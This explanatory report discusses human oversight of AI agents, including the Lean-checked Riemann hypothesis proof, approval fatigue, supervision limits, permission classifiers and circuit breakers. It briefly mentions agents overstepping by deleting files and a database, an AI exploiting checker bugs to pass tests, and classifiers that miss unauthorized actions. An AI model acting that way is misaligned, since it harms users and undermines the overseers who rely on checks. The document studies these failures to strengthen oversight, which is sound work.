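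The main advantage of mathematics is that a computer can check the finished work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking that many steps by hand is impractical, so mathematicians use proof assistants such as Lean. The author, human or AI, writes the theorem and its proof as code. Lean's kernel, a relatively small program, then checks that every step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however persuasive the rest may be.

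Lean can also check individual lemmas during a search. If it accepts a lemma, nobody has to look for mistakes in that lemma's proof, but its check doesn't show whether the lemma helps to prove the theorem. A person can therefore leave much of the checking to software and concentrate on deciding which problem to attack, which strategy to try, which known result might serve as a model, and when to give up. These decisions still take expertise, but they don't require reading every line.

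### How Alpöge and Claude reached the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If this is true, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. In November 2026 Alpöge and an unreleased Claude model proved it, along with a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

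They built on an easier relative of the problem. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits how many points of a certain kind there can be. Its basic idea is to construct a polynomial that equals zero at every such point, preferably many times over. If the polynomial has degree *D* and each point is a zero at least *m* times over, then

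number of points ≤ *D* / *m*

For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 20 zeros of multiplicity 50, meaning that each counts 50 times. A higher multiplicity *m* gives a tighter limit. Mathematicians find the multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number, so the argument doesn't carry over to the original problem.

Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a much simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to a full setting that matched it. Claude then proposed replacing multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which transfer highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, it suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish other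 mathematicians. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

By then, the argument relied on areas of number theory that Alpöge knew only slightly. Alpöge could still recognise a promising analogy but could no longer check all of Claude's technical work.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
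|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a related result |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases hundreds of mathematics papers, including a result that is the first entry in Alpöge's timeline |
| 20 October | Alpöge and Claude settle on the weighted count of primes |
| 16 November | They reach the generalized Riemann hypothesis |
| 20 November | Alpöge releases the proof as Lean code |
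| 21 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify it |

The last stage took about six weeks, but Alpöge had been working with Claude for months.

Almost nobody outside the search expected it to succeed. A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that many of them rarely update their forecasts. Claude put the chance that such an effort would succeed within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A company deciding whether to let such a search continue could therefore learn little from general expectations. These forecasts came from outside the search, so they don't show how well Alpöge could judge its progress.

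### Checking 17 million lines

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written by hand. A prose version exceeded 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Reading it at ten pages an hour, which is fast for advanced mathematics, would take more than 25,000 hours, or over 12 working years.

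The checking took about a day. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out what people should ask about AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four of Buzzard's questions:

1. **Is the statement right?** Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already included the Riemann hypothesis as a statement without a proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
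2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same raw proof file.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several independent checkers in different programming languages.

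The last question matters because Lean can have bugs. In August 2026 its developers published a report on one that affected the kernel's reliability, and an AI that will do anything to pass a test might exploit such a bug. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof therefore come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof as long as standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an exported copy, where malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

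Compiling so much code takes a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to provide access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But nobody had to understand the Riemann proof to check it, and understanding it in a day would have been impossible.

### How much did the human matter?

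Commentators disagree about who deserves the credit. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the result as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the result to "judicious and patient prompting" of the model. Alpöge's account partly supports both views, since Alpöge chose the setting and Claude supplied much of what made it work.

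Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes, a journalist at Quanta Magazine, who contrasts Alpöge, an expert who guided Claude repeatedly over months, with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Some searches evidently succeed without steering. But a list of successes doesn't show how many single prompts failed, or whether one could have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

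The August attempt comes closest to an unguided comparison. Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis when asked, but it produced a different new result, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked out how it related to earlier research. By November, Claude had received much more guidance, but OpenAI had also published its October results, and the model may have been different. Anthropic would learn more by running the same model many times from the same starting point, with and without Alpöge's messages, much as Shen and colleagues tested their automated supervisor.

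Until someone does that, it seems most likely that Alpöge mattered most in choosing the setting and less and less after that. The evidence comes mainly from Alpöge, who had a stake in the result and works for the company that built the model. Alpöge's contribution also differs from most steering of coding agents. Lena only had to notice that a test had changed, but Alpöge had to come up with an idea about where to look, which few people could have done.

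The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in early November with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The result implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). That gave anyone who wanted to change its direction two or three days to understand the work and respond. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof was readable enough for experts to understand it soon afterward.

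In December, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of objects called class groups. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of AI agents that did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). A computer checked the main theorems. The three problems differ too much to show whether guidance speeds up a search, but they show that a mathematician can reach a proof with either one model or a team of agents.

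### DeepMind's AI co-mathematician

Alpöge had to create checkpoints along the way. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe a DeepMind system with built-in checkpoints. They argue that coding agents work well partly because programmers already had design documents, automated tests and version control. Mathematicians do similar things, such as sketching a strategy or testing a conjecture on small cases, but almost none of this is routinely automated.

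The argument is strongest for mathematics written in ordinary prose. For mathematics written in Lean, the kernel checks proofs automatically, somewhat as a test suite checks code. But mathematicians may also need to change the question as they learn more, and a proof that passes the check doesn't help much if they no longer want to prove the original statement.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrate the system on a version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. In this version, the shape has to get around both left and right turns. The session runs roughly like this:

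1. The mathematician uploads a paper and asks for upper limits on the size of such shapes. A coordinating agent first asks which of two open variants to study and whether any new limit would do.
2. The agent proposes a research question and goals. The mathematician changes the wording and approves them, so this step is an approval gate.
3. The coordinator sets up workstreams, each with its own agent. One reviews earlier papers while another designs the method and writes the code. A third starts the computer search once the code is ready.
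4. The workstreams publish partial reports. The mathematician can read them and message the coordinator at any time, and the coordinator passes on new instructions.

The mathematician also gets a "working paper" that changes as the research does. Margin notes show where a claim came from or which lemma is in dispute. Other agents review the arguments, and if a review stalls, the system highlights the passage. If the agents get stuck, the coordinator asks the mathematician for help. These features make the work easier to read mainly by reducing how much a person has to read. If a 60-page draft has three highlighted lemmas, a mathematician can start with those. But the highlights can only show doubts that the agents have, so a false lemma that the author and the reviewers all accept will not be highlighted.

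The software also keeps failed attempts visible, which can be useful because a rejected proof may still be nearly right. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, repaired a proof that the system's own review had rejected. The reviewers had found a real problem, but Lackenby saw a way around it.

The system scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, the highest score of any system evaluated at the time. But the test measures how well the system solves fixed problems, which is little evidence of how well a mathematician can steer it. The early tests with mathematicians are more relevant, but a few successful projects can't show how often people's corrections helped or misled the agents. The version that Zheng and colleagues describe also writes all its proofs informally, so Lean doesn't check its final results. They suggest adding AlphaProof,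 DeepMind's system for formal proofs, for parts that existing libraries can express.

### Proof blueprints in MathCoPilot

MathCoPilot, from the University of Science and Technology of China, connects the checkpoints to the proof assistant Lean. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that most AI provers deliver a complete proof in one go, which gives a mathematician too much to read and no chance to contribute partway. In their system, one agent proposes several strategies, and the mathematician chooses, edits or combines them. Another agent turns the chosen strategy into a proof blueprint, a flowchart of smaller steps.

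A blueprint for Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes could look like this:

| Step | Claim | Depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor | Nothing | Verified |
| B | Multiply any finite list of primes and add 1, and no prime on the list divides the result | Nothing | In progress |
| C | Some prime is missing from the list | A and B | Open |

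The mathematician can click on step B to edit it, ask for an explanation, or have an agent prove it. If the step is too hard, the agents can break it into a smaller blueprint and repeat this as often as necessary.

The system also writes a matching outline in Lean, in which the word "sorry" marks each missing proof. This outline can give an early signal of errors, which informal mathematics lacks. If the Lean proof of step C from steps A and B contains no "sorry" of its own, then C follows from them, even if nobody has proved either yet. Lean can confirm that the parts of a plan fit together before the agents spend weeks on them, but not that the unproved parts are true. A blueprint with nine green boxes and one red one can therefore still be misleading, as in the example with ten lemmas.

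Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 21 undergraduate problems in two ways, for a total of 126 attempts. Writing a proof in ordinary language before translating it into Lean roughly doubled the strict success rate. They also tried two real theorems about numerical methods for differential equations. With a well-formed Lean statement, Claude Opus 4.7 found a verified proof every time, and GPT-5.4 did so almost every time. When the statement was incompatible with the installed version of Lean, both models failed. A mathematician may therefore help more by correcting the formal statement than by suggesting a cleverer proof. Models also varied widely in how well they found errors in deliberately wrong proofs.

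These experiments mostly measure what models can prove, not how much people's choices improve the result. The sample is small, and stronger models have since come out. It is also unclear how well blueprints would work for a proof as long as Alpöge's. If each of the smallest steps took 1,000 lines of Lean, the Riemann proof would have 17,000 steps, too many for one flowchart. Nested blueprints with ten boxes each would need five levels. A mathematician could read the top level in minutes and steer the AI at that level, but the problem might be four levels down.

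### What a machine check leaves open

Lean checks a proof of the statement in the code, which may not be the statement people had in mind. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a statement, and an agent could search forever for a proof. A statement made trivially true by mistake would be more deceptive. If someone required *n* to be both above 3 and below 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be true and Lean would accept a proof in seconds.

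Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but this can take much longer for other theorems. At the time of Buzzard's post, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that these definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them.

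People may also assume that the code covers more than it does. Of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 in which the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had released the code alongside the papers without claiming that it covered more.

A correct Lean proof can also accompany a faulty written one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result on fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written argument. The theorem can still be correct, but someone who studies the written proof may be learning an argument that Lean never checked.

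The formal statement is therefore one of the best places for a person to intervene. It is usually far shorter than the proof, an expert can often read it before the search begins, and a mistake in it can waste the entire run. DeepMind's approval step for goals comes at the right time, but the goals are written in ordinary language. If the search will produce a Lean proof, the mathematician should also approve the Lean version of the goal.

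A machine check also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge and others announced three results on the same day. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks them by how well people have "digested" them. The first, on the flow of fluids without friction, has a human-readable proof. The second, on fluids with friction, has a broadly clear strategy but still needs a properly written paper, and the Riemann proof ranks last.

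Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs, which includes explaining them and eventually finding the "right proof rather than its first proof". Digesting proofs also affects how well people can steer later searches. Alpöge could guide Claude because mathematicians understood why Stepanov's argument worked and where it broke down. Nobody can yet use the new proof in the same way. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, perhaps very soon, and Tao sees some advantage in having a human author to ask about it in the meantime.

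## Can people keep up with the checkpoints they are given?

Hardly anyone could check Claude's proof by reading it, but people also miss mistakes they could easily understand. A developer who knows what a deletion command does may still approve a mistaken one after clicking "yes" fifty times that afternoon. A checkpoint works only if the person reviewing is paying attention, has the right information and can still judge it.

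### Approval fatigue

People who get many permission requests gradually stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

People who approve almost every command may still be paying attention. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. A better test is to show people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

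The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing the prompts. The more favourable claim that people miss about a third of risky commands comes from a browser game rather than an academic study. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses over 40,000 plays, in which people approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats and the players knew to look for them, whereas a developer at work might see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one.

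The game is more useful for showing which threats people miss. Players approved 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored passwords. The threat they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and here the script sent data to an outside server. The script was visible in the log just above the prompt. Players also blocked many harmless commands. For example, 45% blocked one that clears out old build files.

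Approval prompts often give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fall in both groups. Prompts typically show the command but not what it will do to the files.

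People look harder at plans than at individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of permission requests. Users probably reject some plans because they changed their minds rather than because they caught a mistake, but they can at least judge a plan without decoding a command.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among the rest. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, so the more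 aware developers may have been more honest about their habits.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. An automatic approver trained on employees' past approvals would learn partly from those they gave because they were tired.

Fatigue can make a prompt fail the earlier test of when a checkpoint is worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one command in 1,000 would do $2,000 of damage and that reading a prompt costs 20 cents of a developer's time. If the developer catches 17% of dangerous commands, each prompt saves an average of 0.001 × 0.17 × $2,000 = 34 cents. If fatigue lowers that rate to 5%, each prompt saves 10 cents, half of what it costs to read.

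### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in industrial plants. She observed that designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. But designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operators have to do the rest, including taking over when the system fails.

Operators who take over have to diagnose the fault and bring the process back under control, and automation gives them little practice at either. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Similarly, if Lena lets an agent write all her code for a year, she will still have to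 fix the bugs the agent can't, which probably take the most practice.

People who only watch can also lose situation awareness, the ability to notice what is happening, understand it and predict what comes next. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising drones, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out that operators can lose this awareness when they have too much to do, or so little that they get bored. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a system to controlling it. Someone who has been half-watching an agent therefore needs longer to understand a problem, and may not understand it before the next commitment point.

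### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's work, people need knowledge of the field, attention and critical thinking. They maintain these skills by looking for evidence and weighing alternatives themselves, which they do less once an agent does it for them. They then get worse at judging the agent just as they rely on it more. Newcomers may never learn the skills.

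Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link prolonged AI use to weaker skills, less critical thinking and less vigilance. In one, people who wrote essays with help from language models showed less connectivity between brain regions. In another, experienced developers who oversaw coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

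They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train models on people's approvals, and a tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training then makes such summaries more common, which gives the next overseer less reason to look closely.

The evidence supports parts of this argument better than the whole. Writing an essay is quite different from overseeing an agent, and lower brain connectivity may partly mean that the task took less effort. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, so it looks more like fatigue, which a break might cure, than a lasting loss of skill. To tell fatigue from skill loss, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and regularly test how many mistakes they catch when rested.

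Experienced Claude Code users seem to be evidence against the argument, since they approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often than beginners. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes this as a deliberate change of strategy, not recklessness. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the difference, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

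Experienced users may well be good at catching some mistakes and bad at catching others. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because of a risky command. A misunderstanding often affects many steps, so someone who looks at the screen every few minutes has several chances to spot it. A harmful command can take just one step, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's database with a single call.

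Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The company plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the work without AI |
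| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer is not someone who benefits from an approval |

Planted errors seem especially useful because they measure *d*, the reviewer's chance of catching a bad run in the earlier test. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20 planted errors, *d* is about 0.3. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing the agent any better.

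One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

Lost time may be the bigger obstacle. A developer who works without AI one day every two weeks gives up about a tenth of the time the agent would have saved. A company might accept this for the few people who approve changes to a payment system, but probably not for everyone who uses a coding agent.

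### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. For AI agents, it would be:

agents per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore an agent before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the agent's performance back up.

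Suppose an agent can work for 45 minutes between five-minute reviews. One person can supervise 45/5 + 1 = 10 such agents. Reviewing all ten takes 50 minutes, and by then the first agent has worked for 45 minutes since its review and is due for another. If each agent instead needs a five-minute review after every five minutes of work, one person can supervise only 5/5 + 1 = 2.

The formula gives an upper limit that people are unlikely to reach. With ten agents, the person in the example would spend every minute of the day reviewing. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay within that limit, the person could supervise at most seven agents.

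The formula also assumes that the agents need help one at a time. If three need it at once, two have to wait, and an agent also waits if the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time:

agents per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits four minutes on average, the limit falls from 10 to 6 (45/9 + 1). In their simulation of drone missions, including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators didn't notice that a drone needed them. Even when the drones were automated enough that operators only handled exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

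Switching between agents also takes time, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. Olsen and Goodrich note that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows. If keeping track of ten agents doubles the review time to ten minutes, the person can supervise only five of them, even if none ever has to wait.

The formula also gives a higher result when reviews are careless. Someone who spends one minute on each review instead of five can apparently supervise 45/1 + 1 = 46 agents, so approval fatigue would look like a gain in productivity. A trusting user may also raise the result by leaving an agent alone for longer, whether or not it deserves the trust. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) criticises older fan-out models for mixing up what a robot can do with how people behave, which makes their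 predictions too optimistic.

Neglect time is also hard to measure if nobody can tell how well the agent is doing. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. If nobody can read an agent's proof, the neglect time could have run out weeks ago without anyone knowing. The formula doesn't cover people who steer many agents at once through shared instructions, as Sumner did with 64 copies of Claude.

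### Letting a classifier approve routine actions

If people can't read every prompt, software can read most of them instead. An automated approval classifier is a model that checks an agent's actions before they run, passes the routine ones and blocks those that look risky. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic first described it, this works roughly as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go straight through. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo with version control.
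2. For everything else, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case before making a final decision.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to a person.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to approve something dangerous.

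In Anthropic's tests, the reasoning step cut the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily approved overwriting the project's history.

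Cursor's classifier can also open files, because nobody can tell what "python script.py" will do without reading the script. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Interruptions are therefore rare, but they don't report how many dangerous actions the classifier misses, so these figures don't measure how well it protects users.

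Classifiers can still do much better than tired people. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with paid testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring their approval as well would have made almost no difference.

Anthropic also found less harm with auto mode in real use. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, and people may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

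Classifiers are much worse at catching actions that aren't obviously dangerous but change things the user has no permission to change. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this with tasks such as deleting old experiment files, where an agent might also delete a colleague's files. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 unauthorized actions (54%), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93%). Each classifier judged a different set of actions, so these figures aren't a fair ranking of the products.

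Stronger models didn't reliably help. When the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's classifier, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer at the reasoning step and the software treats a refusal as a block. In another test, the classifier with Opus 5.5 also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

The classifiers missed forbidden actions mainly because they hadn't been given the rules. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that forbade them was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files that belonged to both the user and one project. The three products' miss rates on those 132 actions fell from between 67% and 92% to between 8% and 26%. When the agents redid the whole tasks with these limits, they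 proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

This supports Wang, Li and Tian's argument in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that even a perfect model can't supply information the user never gave it. They also found that 15 of the 21 agent products they studied asked people for approval during a run, and they take this as evidence that human involvement is more reliable. The products' makers may also have chosen approval prompts because they are easy to build. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a minute spent setting limits before the run can be worth more than many approvals during it.

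Automated approval is also subject to Bainbridge's irony, because the classifier handles the easy cases and leaves people the hard ones. Fewer prompts may keep people more alert, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But a developer who gets one request after two hours of unattended work may first have to find out what the agent has been doing, which can take much longer than reading the command.

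## How must oversight change where there are no usable checkpoints?

A developer who loses track of an agent can take an hour to catch up if the software waits and the work makes sense once they read it. In other tasks, the damage may be done before anyone can read the agent's request, or the work may not make sense to a person until it is finished. People then have to do more of the oversight before the run, by deciding what the agent may do and how they will check the result, and rely more on software to monitor the agent.

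The right measure depends on why a checkpoint wouldn't help:

| Problem | Response | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events move too fast | Limits set in advance and automatic halts | Software blocks the next action once a total or a rate reaches its limit | Some halts interrupt good work |
| Nobody can judge partial work | A precise goal and a check of the result | People approve the test before the run and apply it afterwards | A mistake can waste the whole run |
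| Nobody can undo the actions | Rehearsal in simulation, then release in stages | Errors show up where they do little harm | Delay, and false confidence if the simulation is unrealistic |
| There are too many steps to watch | Automated monitoring and agent-initiated stops | Software, or the agent itself, picks the moments that need a person | False alarms and missed problems |

Many tasks have more than one of these problems. A trading agent, for example, acts fast and can't take back a completed trade.

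### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets had the problem of speed long before AI agents. In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its program SMARS took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, describes how this went wrong:

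1. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test whether the function still worked.
2. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on its eight SMARS servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.
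3. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. The market opened at 9:30. Orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg, which kept trading after the orders were complete.
5. Staff looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which turned on Power Peg there too.

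In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up when the market opened. But their monitoring tool didn't show the limits, sent no alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, which no software enforced. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in less than a second. No person could have reacted that quickly, but software could have. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of another group's trading strategies.

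A hard limit of $2 million might have caused trouble on ordinary days, because the account also held other kinds of positions. The regulator pointed to another check, comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it, which would have been less likely to stop good trades.

### Circuit breakers

A broker's limits cover only its own trades, but market-wide circuit breakers, which US exchanges introduced after the crash of October 1987, pause trading for everyone. Under the rules in force in March 2020, trading stopped for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 fell 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it was late in the day. A fall of 20% closed the market until the next day. The 7% breaker tripped four times that month, as the pandemic spread.

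A stock market circuit breaker adds a checkpoint to work that would otherwise continue without a pause. It halts trading by rule when prices fall far enough, so nobody has to notice the fall or take responsibility for stopping the market. During the 15-minute halt, people can read the news, look for faulty programs and decide what to buy or sell.

It probably wouldn't have stopped Knight, though, because Knight's orders pushed some shares up and others down without sinking the index. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading. A limit has to be based on something the error changes, which is one reason exchanges also have limits for individual shares.

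Pauses can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before the market closes. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. It had shut the market on two of those days. Many people blamed the small gap between its two thresholds, 5% and 7%, for a rush to sell after the first pause.

### What carries over to agents

The best place for a limit is in the harness, just before a tool call becomes an action. How much an agent can do before the halt depends on how often the software checks:

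largest total before the halt = limit + speed × delay

Suppose an agent pays out $100 of refunds a second and has a daily limit of $3,000. If the software adds up the refunds every ten seconds, the agent can pay up to $4,000. If the software checks each payment before it goes out, the agent never exceeds $3,000.

Knight's failed repair is a reason to stop the agent first and look for the cause afterwards. Staff are more likely to do that if the company has decided beforehand who may stop an agent, and that they may do so without knowing what is wrong. The company also needs a plan for whatever the agent leaves half done. Knight still owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares after SMARS stopped, and its losses came from those shares.

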